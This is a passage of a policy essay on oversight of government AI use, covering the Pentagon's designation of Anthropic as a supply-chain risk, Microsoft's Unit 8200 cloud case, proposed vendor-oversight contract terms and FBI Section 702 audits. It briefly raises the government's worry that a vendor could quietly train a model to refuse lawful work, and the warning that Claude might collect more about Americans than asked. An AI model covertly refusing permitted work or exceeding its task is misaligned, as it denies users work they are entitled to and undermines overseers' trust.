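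Ending the contract might not stop the Pentagon from using the model. OpenAI could withdraw its permission, but an official or the cloud host would still have to delete the model. If nobody did, OpenAI could sue the US government for copyright infringement, but under federal law it could win only money, not an order to stop. Standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during most disputes, though an "other transaction" agreement need not include that term. The president can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies accept and prioritise defence orders.

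The company that can cut off access to a model is often not the company that trained it. Amazon Web Services hosted Claude for the Pentagon, so Amazon, not Anthropic, could have closed a particular account. Microsoft was also the host when it had to decide what to do about Unit 8200.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the NSA. In August 2025, Harry Davies of The Guardian and Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, working with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The system, for which the unit's informal slogan was "a million calls an hour", had been running since 2022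 and covered ordinary people in Gaza and the West Bank as well as suspects.

By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in Europe held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, mostly in the Netherlands. That equals about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not establish that all the data belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told them that officers had used the recordings to help prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

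The project dated back to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked closely with the unit to build a separate, well-protected area of Azure for its data. Some of the company's staff in Israel had served in Unit 8200. An intelligence source said it was not hard to work out what the data was, because the unit would tell Microsoft it had run out of server space for audio files. Microsoft replied that it had not known the unit was storing civilians' calls and had understood the work to be about cybersecurity.

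Both could be true, because an engineer can know that a customer has an enormous and growing collection of audio without knowing whose voices are on it or how the customer got the recordings. But anyone who knew the customer was an eavesdropping agency had good reason to ask. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and nothing on the public record shows that an engineer raised the question with the people who enforced those terms.

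Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May 2025, after press reports and protests by its own employees, it said that reviewers had interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that the military had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The Guardian later reported that senior executives had become worried that some employees in Israel had not told the reviewers everything they knew about Unit 8200. If so, the staff closest to the customer weakened the first inquiry. The Guardian relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft has not published what those employees said.

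Nine days after the August story, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft has promised customers not to read their content, so the reviewers did not listen to recordings or open files. They worked from Microsoft's own business records: accounts, internal documents, and staff emails and messages. These were enough to support parts of the journalists' story, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

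On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of the ministry, including particular storage and AI subscriptions. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith also credited The Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not look for because of its privacy promises.

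Microsoft acted 50 days after publication, when the system had been running for about three years. The effect on the surveillance was probably small. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official told reporters that the cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities. Microsoft stopped the programme from using its services, which has some value, but it did not end the programme.

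Microsoft's review also shows that a vendor can learn enough to act from storage bills and engineers' emails, without reading anything a customer writes. A model vendor on a classified network has much less information, because the host keeps the storage records and the vendor's engineers may not be free to describe their work in an email. Journalists would also find it harder to get sources, because someone inside an American compartment who described a programme to a newspaper would risk prison.

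### A question about the Maduro raid

In January 2026 the Pentagon became worried that Anthropic might one day try to stop a use of Claude. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic official had asked a Palantir executive about Claude's use in the 3 January raid in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, and the executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the official version in the four-page memo that became the basis for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, which had "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). In a sworn declaration two weeks later, he described the episode as a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon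 with operational software.

Anthropic denied the account when it first appeared, and later suggested in court that the matter was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and on 26 February he wrote publicly that it had never objected to particular military operations.

Nobody has published the executive's words. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record does not show whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the job, if the operation was moral or legal, or something else. A supplier might reasonably ask about capability, morality or legality. Michael heard one company's impression of another company's remark, and he named nothing that Anthropic had done to interfere. His fear made sense only if Anthropic could have switched Claude off, and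 the government later stopped arguing that it could.

### The refusal

The larger dispute had started months earlier, in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its general chatbot portal. It told Anthropic to replace all its limits on use with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its terms for as long as the Pentagon had been using Claude.

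Michael and Amodei argued about this by email from December to March and traded drafts of contract language. Amodei defended the ban on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, because Anthropic's testing had not shown that Claude could be trusted with such grave decisions. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

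According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering to relax a flat ban, but Michael took the offer as a demand for a place in the chain of command. His memo told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He was exaggerating, but the difference would matter little to an officer who needed an exception and had only minutes to decide.

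Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

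Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on the 5th the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove the company's products.

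On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a national-security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's objection was about as mild as a vendor's objection can be. It declined to sign a new term, offered an orderly handover, and kept supplying the old product under the old limits. It did not interfere with the copies of Claude the Pentagon already had.

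### One determination, two laws

Hegseth's finding of 3 March rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law about military purchasing, in a trial court in California. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018.

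| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
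| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and much of its evidence was Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin also found that the wider measures went far beyond any security problem. The ban covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from defence contractors even for civilian work. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

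The Washington judges were applying a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read its key verbs by their dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that to "manipulate" a product was to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" a function was to decline to allow it. On this reading, neither word implies a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the law was about what a company does, not why.

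Anthropic replied that it could not touch a deployed model, but Katsas was concerned about the next one. Anthropic trains each new version and so decides what it will refuse, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This concern has some basis, because a military that depends on AI will need new versions, and each one arrives with whatever behaviour its developer trained into it. But the same is true of OpenAI, Google and every other supplier. The Pentagon and its cloud hosts also test each new version of Claude before it goes into use, so they have a chance to notice refusals that would obstruct lawful work. Testing could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and the government's lawyers told Lin they feared that a company would quietly alter its model in this way in advance to fit its own moral views. They offered no evidence that Anthropic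 had done so or planned to.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage, and that Congress had not been aiming at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product. Under the majority's reading, she argued, any supplier willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon disliked would present not just a risk of manipulation but a certainty of it. A company replacing Anthropic would therefore have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

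The two courts can both be right about the statutes. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower definition. They disagree on free speech, where they draw different conclusions from the same week in February. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, he said, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. In his account, Hegseth acted only when Amodei turned down the contract term. Lin noted that the limits had been in place all along without any complaint about security, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute.

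Katsas has the better explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, which is that Anthropic would not agree to a term the Pentagon wanted. He has more trouble explaining why a failed negotiation became a finding of national-security risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased because Anthropic was using the talks for publicity and becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. That is hard to reconcile with Katsas's finding of no causal connection at all between the company's speech and its exclusion. The government also argued to Lin that it would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever rights the contract gave it, which she took as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic.

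The judges disagreed partly because the majority in Washington thought courts owed more deference to the Pentagon's national security assessments. The court had reasoned similarly in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin did not think deference could extend to accepting a risk for which she saw no evidence.

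Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon requests (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request for a rehearing (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's concerns supports the opposite conclusion.

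The full court grants few such requests, but Morse (2026) thinks it will probably grant this one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, he counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

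### What this means for an employee who asks questions

Neither court held that asking a question makes a company a security risk. The majority in Washington based its test on control over how a product works, and an OpenAI engineer does not change the smuggling tool by asking why it contains a file from Ohio.

The Maduro episode is less reassuring, because a single remark by an Anthropic executive, passed on by another company, ended up in the memo that justified excluding the firm from the Pentagon's supply chain. An embedded engineer talks to Palantir's staff and to officers all day. She may only want to find out whether the model can handle a task, but she can't control how the person she asks will describe the conversation, or to whom. Her employer has good reason to tell her to be careful, and the easiest way to do that is to ask about fewer things.

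She would be on riskier ground if she tried to stop the search. Suppose she persuades her colleagues in San Francisco to add a rule that blocks searches on American home addresses. They would be controlling how the product operates and declining to allow a function, which comes close to the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny". It would not matter that they had announced the rule and meant well. CCIA complains that the decision treats open licensing terms as hostile acts.

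OpenAI has a partial answer, since the Pentagon agreed that OpenAI would control its own safety stack. Hegseth would also have to decide that the rule created a real risk and that no milder remedy would be enough. But on the majority's reasoning, a supplier with more effective safeguards is more exposed, and OpenAI says its safeguards can stop a request, whereas Anthropic's limits existed only on paper.

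The rulings may also affect what people at AI companies are willing to say to each other. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. They had an interest in the outcome, and they were writing about public debate. An engineer at a command has less protection than they do, because she speaks in private, about secrets, to a customer who can send her home.

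If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a vendor that enforces its limits openly would be safe from this statute. Its engineer could help block a search without putting the company at risk of a designation, although the Pentagon could still end the contract.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that decisions about lawful military operations belong to people who answer to voters. After the ruling in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that a company supplying something critical creates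 uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Thayer's version is the one worth taking seriously. Nobody elected Amodei, and an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier will approve. That is a good argument against real-time approval and any hidden way to switch off a model, but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides have written down in advance. A commander who knows that Claude is not available for autonomous weapons can plan around it, as he plans around a truck that cannot cross a river. The Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's limits through its contractors and had used Claude under those limits for more than a year.

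Suppliers have limited lawful government uses of their products before. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of several of its drugs so that American prisons could not use them in executions, which elected legislatures had authorised. Pfizer did not stop any state from carrying out an execution, but so many other manufacturers had taken the same position that some states struggled to find drugs, and a few turned to other methods.

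That history supports both sides. Any one company is free to decline to take part, but if every company able to make the product declines, together they have made public policy without giving voters a say. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and by May eight companies had signed up for the classified networks. With that many alternatives, Anthropic's refusal seems to be a veto only over the use of Claude.

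The Pentagon's argument also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Government lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may not review their decisions for years. The AT&T splitters had been copying traffic since about 2003, and in 2015 judges were still arguing over who could sue. Voters cannot hold anyone to account for a programme they have never heard of. This weakens the claim that elections already hold the government accountable, though it does not give a company the right to decide in the government's place.

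Anthropic's position is that a supplier may set honest limits on what it sells, and may walk away if the customer won't accept them. Its case is strongest where the limit rests on what it knows about the product. Anthropic has tested Claude more than anyone else, so if it concludes that the model is not reliable enough to choose targets alone, the Pentagon should want to hear that. The ban on mass surveillance rests less on such knowledge. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user meant it to, but most of the argument was about privacy and gaps in the law. It can't claim special expertise on those subjects, so its opinion counts for no more than anyone else's, though it may still decline to sell.

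Anthropic stated its limits openly, but it had no way to tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. A limit that nobody can check mostly helps the company feel it acted responsibly, unless the customer chooses to respect it.

Heidy Khlaaf's objection that AI companies have a conflict of interest in judging their own products applies here, but their judgements do not always favour their sales. When Anthropic said that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons, it was arguing against its own sales. It later estimated that the government's measures could cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. A reputation for safety may win it other customers, but sellers are generally easier to believe when they say that their product cannot do something than when they say that it can.

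Khlaaf's point is stronger when a company clears itself, as Amodei did over the use of Claude in the war with Iran. OpenAI says its safeguards will hold, and OpenAI itself will report whether they did. Microsoft's first review, which found nothing wrong, also relied heavily on its own staff's accounts.

### A veto and a duty to report

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a veto and a duty to report as the same power. A veto would let the vendor stop the search for protesters, while a duty to report would require the engineer to tell someone about it and leave the decision to that person. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". None of his objections to a veto is a reason to forbid a report. If the engineer reports the search to the Pentagon's inspector general, an official of the elected government decides what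 happens next.

It matters who receives the report. If she tells OpenAI's executives, they might respond by threatening to leave, which would make her report the first step in a veto. That seems to be roughly what Michael feared after the Maduro raid. A report that stays within the government, with an inspector general or the congressional committees, would give the company no leverage. The Pentagon would find it hard to object to that on democratic grounds, since Congress is elected too.

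A vendor may also have good reason to prefer a report to a veto. A company with the power to stop an operation would share the blame for the ones it allowed. It would also need staff who could judge a target or a surveillance order in minutes, using the same intelligence as the commanders. No AI company employs such people or could easily get them security clearances. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

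A duty to report cannot stop a search that government lawyers have approved and that only a red line on OpenAI's website forbids. An inspector general who received the engineer's report would be right to close the case. OpenAI could then refuse to renew its contract and give the Pentagon time to find another supplier, but it would have to decide with very little information about the search and after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

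## What would make oversight of government AI use more reliable?

A contract clause that lets named vendor employees read the deployment's logs would help most, because the later steps of oversight can't begin until someone has seen how the models are used. But access to logs would not be enough on its own. Justice Department lawyers have been able to read the FBI's search logs for years, with a court's backing, and still did not know about some searches because the FBI never logged them.

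### Seven terms to negotiate

An AI company that wanted its support staff to work as overseers would need roughly these terms.

| Term | Step it repairs | Main cost | Likely government objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to read prompts, outputs and logs | See the use | Storage, and a tempting target for foreign spies | Outsiders would learn about operations and sources |
| An oversight post separate from engineering | Recognise it as misuse | A cleared person at each site who builds nothing | The command has its own lawyers for this |
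| Cleared recipients at the company | Report it | Months of waiting for clearances | Checking on a customer gives nobody a need to know |
| A named official who must answer by a deadline | Have someone decide | Lawyers' time | A supplier would be questioning officers |
| A right to suspend one application or account | Stop it | Legitimate work stops too | A supplier could interrupt an operation |
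| Rotation, and pay that does not depend on sales | Recognise it and report it | Lost knowledge of the unit, and posts that are hard to fill | Newcomers slow the unit down and learn its secrets |
| Published yearly counts of incidents | All five, by showing whether they work | Readers may misinterpret the numbers | Adversaries could track how active a command is |

A clause that requires logging has to define what gets logged. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. A duty to log surveillance might therefore leave out all of the Ohio searches. A safer clause would cover any prompt, file or automated step that returns information about an identifiable person, and would forbid erasing the record for a year. The vendor's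 reviewer could read the log in the command's secure rooms, so that no copy leaves them.

One reviewer at each of the US military's eleven combatant commands, on the pay OpenAI advertises for its engineers, would cost a total of $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year, compared with a contract worth up to $200 million. Finding people with security clearances would be much harder than paying them, so the company would be tempted to give the reviewers some engineering work. The contract should forbid that and list compliance checks among its tasks. Reading the logs would then be work the government had ordered, which answers the need-to-know objection for the reviewers and their cleared colleagues at the company.

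Rotating reviewers is harder to get right because a reviewer needs months to learn what a unit's tools are for, and moving her every year would waste much of what she learns. A colleague from another command could instead recheck a random sample of her logs, as second teams did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

The Pentagon would probably resist the right to suspend service more than any other term, but the contract could define that right narrowly. Suppose the reviewer questions the search for protesters. The named official, perhaps the command's senior lawyer, has 24 hours to confirm in writing that someone with authority approved it. If the official signs, the search continues, and OpenAI's remedy is to leave when the contract ends. If nobody signs, OpenAI may suspend that one application. An exception for threats to life would cover most emergencies, and the FBI's rules for searching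 Americans' communications already include such an exception.

Under this arrangement, the company could not block anything that an official was willing to sign for. It would do little against a programme approved at the top except leave a signed record that a court or Congress could find later. It also carries a legal risk for the company, because even a limited power to suspend could count against it under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the supply-chain law. A promise from this defense secretary might not bind the next.

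### A review body inside the company

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, approaches the problem from the company's side. Its author, who had left Google DeepMind, wrote it with Google's sales team, lawyers and military customers in mind. It proposes two red lines. One requires human control over each decision to use force. The other forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody has individually identified as subjects of investigation. For anyone in the United States, individual analysis would also need a judge's approval, so the search for protesters would be prohibited even if government lawyers had approved it.

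A review body of seven members would check contracts against those red lines. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that serve government customers. Those two would not review their own deals. The seventh would be an outside expert in a field such as the law of war. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence. Reviewing a sensitive contract would normally take ten business days.

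The body could not block a contract. If it found a violation and the chief executive went ahead anyway, the company would record an override and report the total to all its AI staff each year. Employees could also ask whether their own project complied. Anyone who learned that leaders had overruled a finding about their project could refuse to keep working on it, without needing to know the classified details.

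The framework is stricter about how the company delivers its models. Work that touches either red line would have to run where the company can monitor it and can suspend a user within 72 hours. Cleared staff with enough access to judge compliance would do the monitoring. If the customer obstructed them, the company would have 15 days to restore access or suspend the service. Air-gapped networks would get only models built for narrow tasks such as translation, on licences that expire after 12 months.

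These delivery rules would fix most of the five steps, but the Pentagon is unlikely to accept them. It would have to either stop using commercial models for targeting and much intelligence work on air-gapped networks or connect those networks to the vendor. The framework also includes a request for the legal memos behind an "all lawful use" clause, which the government often withholds from Congress. A company that insisted on all these terms would probably lose the contract to another supplier.

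The count of overrides is more practical because the company can adopt it without asking the Pentagon. It depends on employees caring about the number, as Google's did about Project Maven in 2018. It would be stronger if the company published the total. The framework instead has a company lawyer attend every meeting to keep the discussions legally privileged. A lawyer's presence does not by itself make a conversation privileged, so the company may be promising its reviewers more secrecy than a court would allow.

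Congress could require some of these terms of every supplier, so that companies wouldn't fear losing contracts to less demanding rivals. So far it has focused on the models themselves. The defence policy act signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and write common standards for testing them. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for auditable methods and documentation. Testing a model before use is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle who reviews the logs after an analyst has used the model.

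### The NSA's alert list

Government overseers have legal powers that contracts are unlikely to give vendors, so their results suggest the best that vendor staff could achieve. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve intelligence surveillance, began letting the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. The court let analysts search the records only with phone numbers they had reasonable, specific grounds to link to terrorism.

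The NSA was meanwhile using an automated alert list to compare each day's new records with thousands of other numbers. In January 2009, 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers met the court's standard. Justice Department lawyers realised this when NSA staff briefed them on the programme that month, and they told the court within days. By then the NSA had been using the list this way for more than two and a half years while subject to the court's orders, and had repeatedly described it to the judges inaccurately.

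The NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each number it searched. The public learned of the violations in 2013, when the government declassified the rulings after Edward Snowden's leaks. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the provision the NSA had relied on expired in 2020.

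The court could have stopped the searches at any time, but it did not know they were happening because the people describing the software to it did not fully understand the software.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

Justice Department audits of the FBI provide better evidence because they produced figures over several years. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. When those foreigners talk to Americans, the Americans' messages can end up in the database too, and the FBI can search its share of the data by an American's name. Each search must seek foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts and avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

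DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that auditors saw no serious problems in the first years. Violations increased from about 2016, many of them from batch jobs, in which one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Improper searches continued in 2020 and 2021, including searches on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. The protest-related searches are similar to the hypothetical case of the analyst who wants protesters' names.

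Part of the trouble was that the auditors and the FBI interpreted the rules differently. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that the two sides' lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions and that poor communication between them had substantially delayed reports of violations to the court. An AI company and the Pentagon would have the same disagreement over what "intentionally" means, and they would have no judge to settle it.

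In 2018 the court noticed that the CIA and the NSA made analysts write down why they were searching for an American, while the FBI did not. The FBI added a menu of ready-made reasons, which the court doubted. FBI staff have had to explain the search in their own words since 2021, and to do so before it runs since 2023. An AI tool could easily include a box for the same kind of explanation. This would help with the second of the five steps, because a reviewer who reads "possible contact of smuggler, see case file" can check the file, while the prompt alone may contain only coordinates.

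The FBI also changed its systems in mid-2021 so that a search left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. Searches of that data then fell sharply.

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation of foreign hackers inflated the 2021 figure. The last figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Most of the decline came before April 2024, when Congress wrote many of the FBI's reforms into law and added new ones. The law required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

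In the first year of the new law, the department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches, counting repeats, and found that 127 broke the rules. Of those, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, 37 because of typing errors, 13 because they were too broad (usually because the user had forgotten to apply an approved limit), and 18 because they lacked enough facts to justify them. Overall, 99.3 percent of the searches met the standard, compared with 82 percent in an internal FBI audit of a 2020–21 sample.

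The lawyers could read every search because there were only about 35 each working day. A network that handles a million prompts a day would need something like the FBI's method, in which users mark the searches that concern Americans and auditors read all of those. In 2021 the auditors found that users had mislabelled more than 60,000 searches, and over 90 percent of those were about Americans but marked as being about foreigners. The auditors therefore also sample searches marked as foreign, and a military AI programme would have to do the same.

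Close auditing may deter staff from legitimate use, and the Pentagon would be right to raise that concern. Some FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they feared staff were skipping searches they ought to run. Colleagues talked of "FISA jail", although the FBI had found negligence in only six of more than 800 reviewed cases. Nobody has studied how much of the decline in searches came from fear, paperwork or the change in the default. If analysts stopped using a good tool because any prompt might lead to an inquiry, their unit could miss a real threat.

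Auditing still works better than relying on staff to report their own breaches. The FBI relies on self-reporting in other inquiries, known as assessments, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts breaches, according to GAO (2026). The Justice Department reviews a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about once every four years.

### The searches nobody logged

All these compliance figures depend on the FBI's logs. The Justice Department's lawyers cannot open the FBI's search systems, so the FBI sends them a list of searches each week. In August 2024 the lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick a name from the people in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The FBI did not count this as a search, and nobody wrote down a reason, asked for approval or audited the result.

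The department told the court that it had switched off the filter in early 2025, according to Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants these searches to require a warrant. The court (FISC) discussed the matter in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which the government released that September, 13 months after the auditors had found out.

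People disagree about how much this undermines the good results. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop (*The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026) that most of the filtered searches would probably have complied, because users were narrowing down results they were already allowed to see, but he conceded that nobody has the data. Laperruque told the same publication that the audits still rely on the FBI to log everything and hand it over. Both are probably right. The reforms seem to have cut improper searches substantially, but the 2024 total is too low by an unknown amount, and the compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI recorded.

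The problem came back when the FBI, according to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, began using a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The Center says the NSA and the CIA had such tools too. The court reportedly ruled in March 2026 that using such a filter to look for an American counts as a search. The administration planned to appeal.

AI will probably create more of these gaps. An agent asked to summarise a smuggler's contacts may look up forty people without the analyst typing any of their names. Whether each lookup counts as a search will depend on how the software is written and how "search" is defined, and a mistake in either will leave the log incomplete.

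The duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, and Section 702 itself expired on 12 June after Congress failed to renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance can continue under existing court orders, with the court still overseeing it, for up to a year after the orders were issued, which probably means until March 2027. One pending bill would restore Section 702 unchanged. Another, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search the data for an American, so a judge would have to approve the search beforehand instead of an auditor reviewing it afterwards.

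### The government's overseers since 2025

Inspectors general have the broadest powers of any overseer inside the executive branch, but less job security than they used to have. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate anyone. The Justice Department's inspector general's office had an acting head, William Blier, when it published its Section 702 review in October 2025 (announced in DOJ OIG, 2025). By January 2026 it had a different acting head, Don Berthiaume.

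Acting heads can still produce critical work. Berthiaume's office reported that FBI investigators had asked agents improper questions about their politics and religion during security clearance reviews (Washington Times, 2026). That finding should also interest vendor staff, whose jobs depend on similar reviews.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, would be well placed to measure how often a classifier misses misuse. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost three of its four members in January 2025 when Trump removed the Democrats. That left it without the quorum it needs to act as a board, although its staff later published a report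 on Section 702.

The FBI's internal audit office has shrunk as well. It had more than a dozen vacancies when the inspector general reviewed it, and a hiring freeze had held up its candidates. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and no longer have its own assistant director. The assistant director resigned the next month.

Congress keeps its full legal powers but has struggled to use them. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a failed House vote on Section 702 during a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies. The Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee wrote to the administration asking it to publish the court's March ruling within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden read their letter into the record on 30 April,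 but the ruling was still unpublished on 22 June. A judge also had to order the Justice Department to release records of Section 702 violations. Eddington (2026) complained a month later in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* that the department was still withholding them.

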